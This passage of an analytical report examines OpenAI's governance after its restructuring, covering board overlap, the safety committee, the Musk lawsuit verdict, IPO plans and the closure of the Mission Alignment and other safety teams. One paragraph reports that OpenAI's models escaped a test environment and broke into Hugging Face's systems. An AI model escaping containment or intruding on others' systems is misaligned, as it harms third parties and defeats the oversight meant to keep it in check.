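Under the 2019 structure, the duty to put the mission first also covered lobbying. Its practical effect is unclear, since the April letter cites reports that OpenAI privately lobbied against regulation while publicly supporting it. But an attorney general could have challenged that lobbying directly as a breach of the duty. Now the state would probably have to argue that the Foundation's directors breached their own duty by leaving the PBC's directors in place, which is a harder case to bring.

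### The coalition's verdict and the first year

In November 2025, Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition valued the safety rule and the SSC's approval rights most. It regretted that the nonprofit would not govern AGI itself, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer excluded AGI. It also said the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively, because they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings.

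The coalition named five indicators to watch over the next year:

1. Directors who sit on both boards take their divided loyalties seriously.
2. The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise.
3. It appoints a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC.
4. The SSC gets staff and resources.
5. OpenAI tells the public more about its decisions.

The overlap between the boards has hardly changed. In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not for Private Gain (2026) notes that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

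On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, to its board but not to the PBC's. This is the clearest progress on any of the five. It also met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors be off the PBC's board within a year. But OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that someone would leave the PBC's board. The Foundation added a new director instead, so nine of its 11 directors remained on both boards.

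The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". These critics are a separate group from Not for Private Gain, though they cite its work. They had already complained to Bonta about the board structure in May 2026. The report also lists directors' outside interests. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These interests matter because the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide which of its own directors are independent, though they do not prove that any decision was improper.

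The remaining indicators looked worse in September 2026. Not for Private Gain found that the Foundation had no chief executive, and it found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the SSC oversee the PBC. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on the mission, which was due soon. When asked about safety research staff at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The PBC does employ the researchers, but the Foundation has final authority on safety under the memoranda, so Taylor's description is a little worrying.

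There is some evidence that the SSC uses its powers. Besides the two formal delays he described in court, Kolter said the committee's requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not give enough detail to show how serious the concerns were.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC before the attack. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The record shows poor safety decisions more clearly than a breach of the rule, because the rule concerns what directors may consider and nothing published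 shows that profit drove their choices.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit failed because he had sued too late, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The nine-person jury in Oakland reached that finding on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and it barred both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

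The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped in a breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore does not establish which side was right about the mission, and it did not test the October 2025 terms, which the attorneys general can still enforce.

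### The planned stock market listing

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. Barmann's *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI left the timing open. By December 1, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

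Going public would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and the mission, because the minimum stake needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion, at the $852 billion valuation, to $2 million. The mission-only rule should protect directors' safety decisions from lawsuits seeking more profit, but it would give their other decisions less protection.

Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the IPO. The memorandum does not end those powers when the company lists. But the Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and nearly all of its members also sit on the company's board.

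## How the team ended, and what its end was taken to signal

OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team about three months after completing its restructuring. Platformer first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams "in recent weeks" and that Achiam would become chief futurist.

OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). The company did not say which teams the employees had joined. A Chinese business report from July, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), adds that OpenAI said the employees were still doing similar work, which is hard to check without knowing where they went. The same report states that Achiam lost the power to review new products before launch, though nothing else known about his job suggests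 that he ever had it.

### The chief futurist role

Achiam introduced himself in the new role on February 11 in an OpenAI newsletter, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. He mentioned that he had most recently been Head of Mission Alignment, but not that the team had closed. He wrote that his goal was to support the mission "by studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and in government.

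They planned to write about the unexpected ways in which AI might interact with world events and with progress in other sciences. They also planned to cover test-time compute (letting a model think for longer to get a better answer) and its implications for markets and for competition between nations. The newsletter also presented a paper on international security in which Achiam, Pruet and others at OpenAI argued that uncertainty about AI's effects is itself a strategic risk, because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate.

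As chief futurist, Achiam studied the outside world, whereas his earlier role had focused on OpenAI itself. Altman had originally asked him to work across the company and get its culture right, and his team had explained the mission to staff. Achiam wrote that he now wanted to work out "what can go wrong" with AI, but nothing in his description of the new job concerned how OpenAI should behave. Nobody is known to have taken over that internal work.

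### Achiam's departure

In early July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave on July 24, after nine years at OpenAI and less than six months as chief futurist. Another Chinese report, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), carries his farewell message in translation. He wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, but had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. Now that the public had some idea of what AI could become, he thought he could work for the mission just as well outside a leading laboratory. OpenAI had not named a successor.

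Some Chinese coverage nevertheless treated his exit as a sign of a growing rift between safety and commerce at OpenAI. The message does not support that interpretation, but its friendly tone is only weak evidence against it. Achiam held shares worth millions of dollars in OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, and people in that position seldom complain publicly when they leave.

Achiam left during a wave of senior departures. Fortune (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in early July, a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face incident. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganization. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But the heads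 of sales and applications also left, so it is not clear that the remark was about Achiam.

### The word "safely"

Twelve days after Achiam introduced his new role, a second story suggested that OpenAI was retreating from its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, had dropped "safely" from the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, said it signaled that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products".

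Gioino wrote that every previous filing had contained the word, but her list of the texts shows it only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. Every filing from 2016 to 2023 did mention "safe" AI technology in its description, though, so the 2024 filing was the first with no reference to safety.

The new wording in the tax filing for 2024 did not change the nonprofit's legal purpose, since its 2020 articles already used almost the same words. For several years OpenAI's tax filings had worded the mission differently from the articles, and the filing for 2024 brought the two into line. The Charter states the mission in the same way and mentions safety when explaining how OpenAI will pursue it. Critics of the restructuring used this wording too. In April 2025, seven months before the filing came out, NBC DFW quoted one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that he liked OpenAI's mission to "ensure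 that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The new sentence is in some ways more demanding than the old one because it also covers AGI from other developers. The mission in the 2022 and 2023 filings covered only AI that OpenAI built.

Ebrahim's more persuasive argument is that it would be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety, because neither organization's mission now mentions it explicitly. An AI system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, so the mission implies some concern for safety, but it leaves the directors to decide how much. That discretion has mattered more since October 2025, because the mission is now the only thing the company's directors may consider on safety and security issues. The memoranda, however, refer to safety by name and give the SSC power to act on it, which a description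 in a tax return never did.

The filing also dropped the statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though this drew less attention. That claim was hard to maintain by late 2024. According to Gioino, OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured. Deleting the phrase made the filing more accurate, and critics of the restructuring may find this the more worrying change.

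### How many safety teams OpenAI closed

Critics saw the end of the Mission Alignment team as part of a pattern. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Panda counts two, Superalignment and Mission Alignment, while TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts three and leaves out Mission Alignment.

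The clearest case is Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said his disagreements with the company had reached a breaking point and called for a change of culture. Within weeks OpenAI announced the SSC, initially under Altman. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described it as a new team with the same mandate. That overstates the resemblance, because a committee that reviews safety decisions does not replace researchers who work on an unsolved technical problem.

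AGI Readiness also closed in 2024. OpenAI's reasons for closing it are less well documented.

The Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company then denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its story and apologized,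 saying it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on August 18.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. TNW noted that both sides agreed that different people were now responsible for different risks. It raised the concern that no single group still held the whole picture, but it also gave the case for the change: a central team's warnings can go unread, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on them. In early August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical, so the process for spotting such risks still worked at least once.

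The *OpenAI Report Card* wrongly claims that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness "right before the Hugging Face incident". Even in the Financial Times' version, OpenAI dissolved the team after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The mistake matters because it suggests that closing the team may have allowed the attack to happen. The report card also says in one place that OpenAI dissolved all four teams after the restructuring, but Superalignment and AGI Readiness had closed more than a year before it.

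Closing Mission Alignment did not reduce OpenAI's safety capacity, because the team did no technical research, tested no models and could not stop a release. The team's job was to promote the mission, so critics who say that OpenAI now puts fewer staff behind its mission can fairly cite the closure. Four is too high a count of the safety teams OpenAI has lost. Nobody disputes that two closed, and a third either closed or lost its leader and its separate structure.

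### Why OpenAI may have closed the team

OpenAI's only known explanation is that the change was routine. Outsiders have to judge that explanation against the team's history, and at least three others are possible.

One explanation is that the team really did speak up for the mission inside OpenAI and was pushed aside. A dispute of that kind usually leaves evidence, such as a decision the team had fought or a leader who complained on the way out. Superalignment's end left both kinds of evidence, but Mission Alignment's left neither. Achiam did criticize the subpoenas publicly in October 2025, a few months before the team closed, but he then defended the restructuring, took a new title and testified for the company. A team that lost an argument quietly might leave the same record, so this explanation is possible, but little evidence supports it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024), a month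 before the team existed, that OpenAI was increasingly marginalizing people who focused on AGI safety. His remark gives a reason to expect that the team would struggle but does not show that it did.

Stronger evidence of conflict over dissent comes from October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. After they posted it, the company said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI may have become less tolerant of dissent in the year after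 Achiam's post, but his case was different because nobody accused him of mishandling information.

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted the team for reassurance while it tried to loosen its legal ties to the mission. If so, it would have created the team when the plan emerged, focused its work on the public and closed it once regulators had agreed. The dates fit well. Altman announced Achiam's role on the day Reuters reported the plan, and the team closed soon after the attorneys general dropped their objections. Much of the team's known work was outreach to charities and philanthropists. In April 2025, OpenAI also set up a commission to advise on its nonprofit work, whose members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission could help the company's credibility while it needed approval from California's attorney general.

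But OpenAI still needed to reassure outsiders in February 2026, because it was about to face a jury over the claim that it had betrayed its mission and was heading for a stock market listing. If it had kept the team for appearances, it would have had good reason to keep it a few months longer. The conditions set by the attorneys general also concern directors, share rights and the SSC, and do not depend on the team. Reassuring outsiders is a plausible reason for creating the team, but it explains the closure less well.

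The new legal duties could also have made the team unnecessary. OpenAI is not known to have offered this explanation, though it would be the most flattering one for the company. The SSC's role did become more important. Fortune (2025) reported that the two states had made Zico Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements, and Kolter said the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". But when Paul Christiano joined the committee, he described its job as overseeing risk management (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). The committee does not explain the mission to new employees or hold events for charities. Outside safety and security, directors may now balance the mission against profit, so if anything OpenAI has more need of people who argue for the mission.

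Some of the team's work may have moved to another body. The three researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council", and wrote that these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. It is unclear what the council does or whether it is connected to Achiam's old team.

The evidence best fits OpenAI's own explanation, that this was a routine reorganization. Nobody was dismissed, the team's leader got a new post, and similar changes took place elsewhere in the company, as one would expect in a routine reorganization. The team was also small, and twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cites. But this explanation would fit almost any quiet closure. A company can drop a function through a routine reorganization because nobody senior cares enough to keep it.

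The most useful missing fact is what the seven employees did next. If some of them still explain the mission to OpenAI's staff, the company only moved the work, but if they all went to unrelated jobs, it gave the work up.
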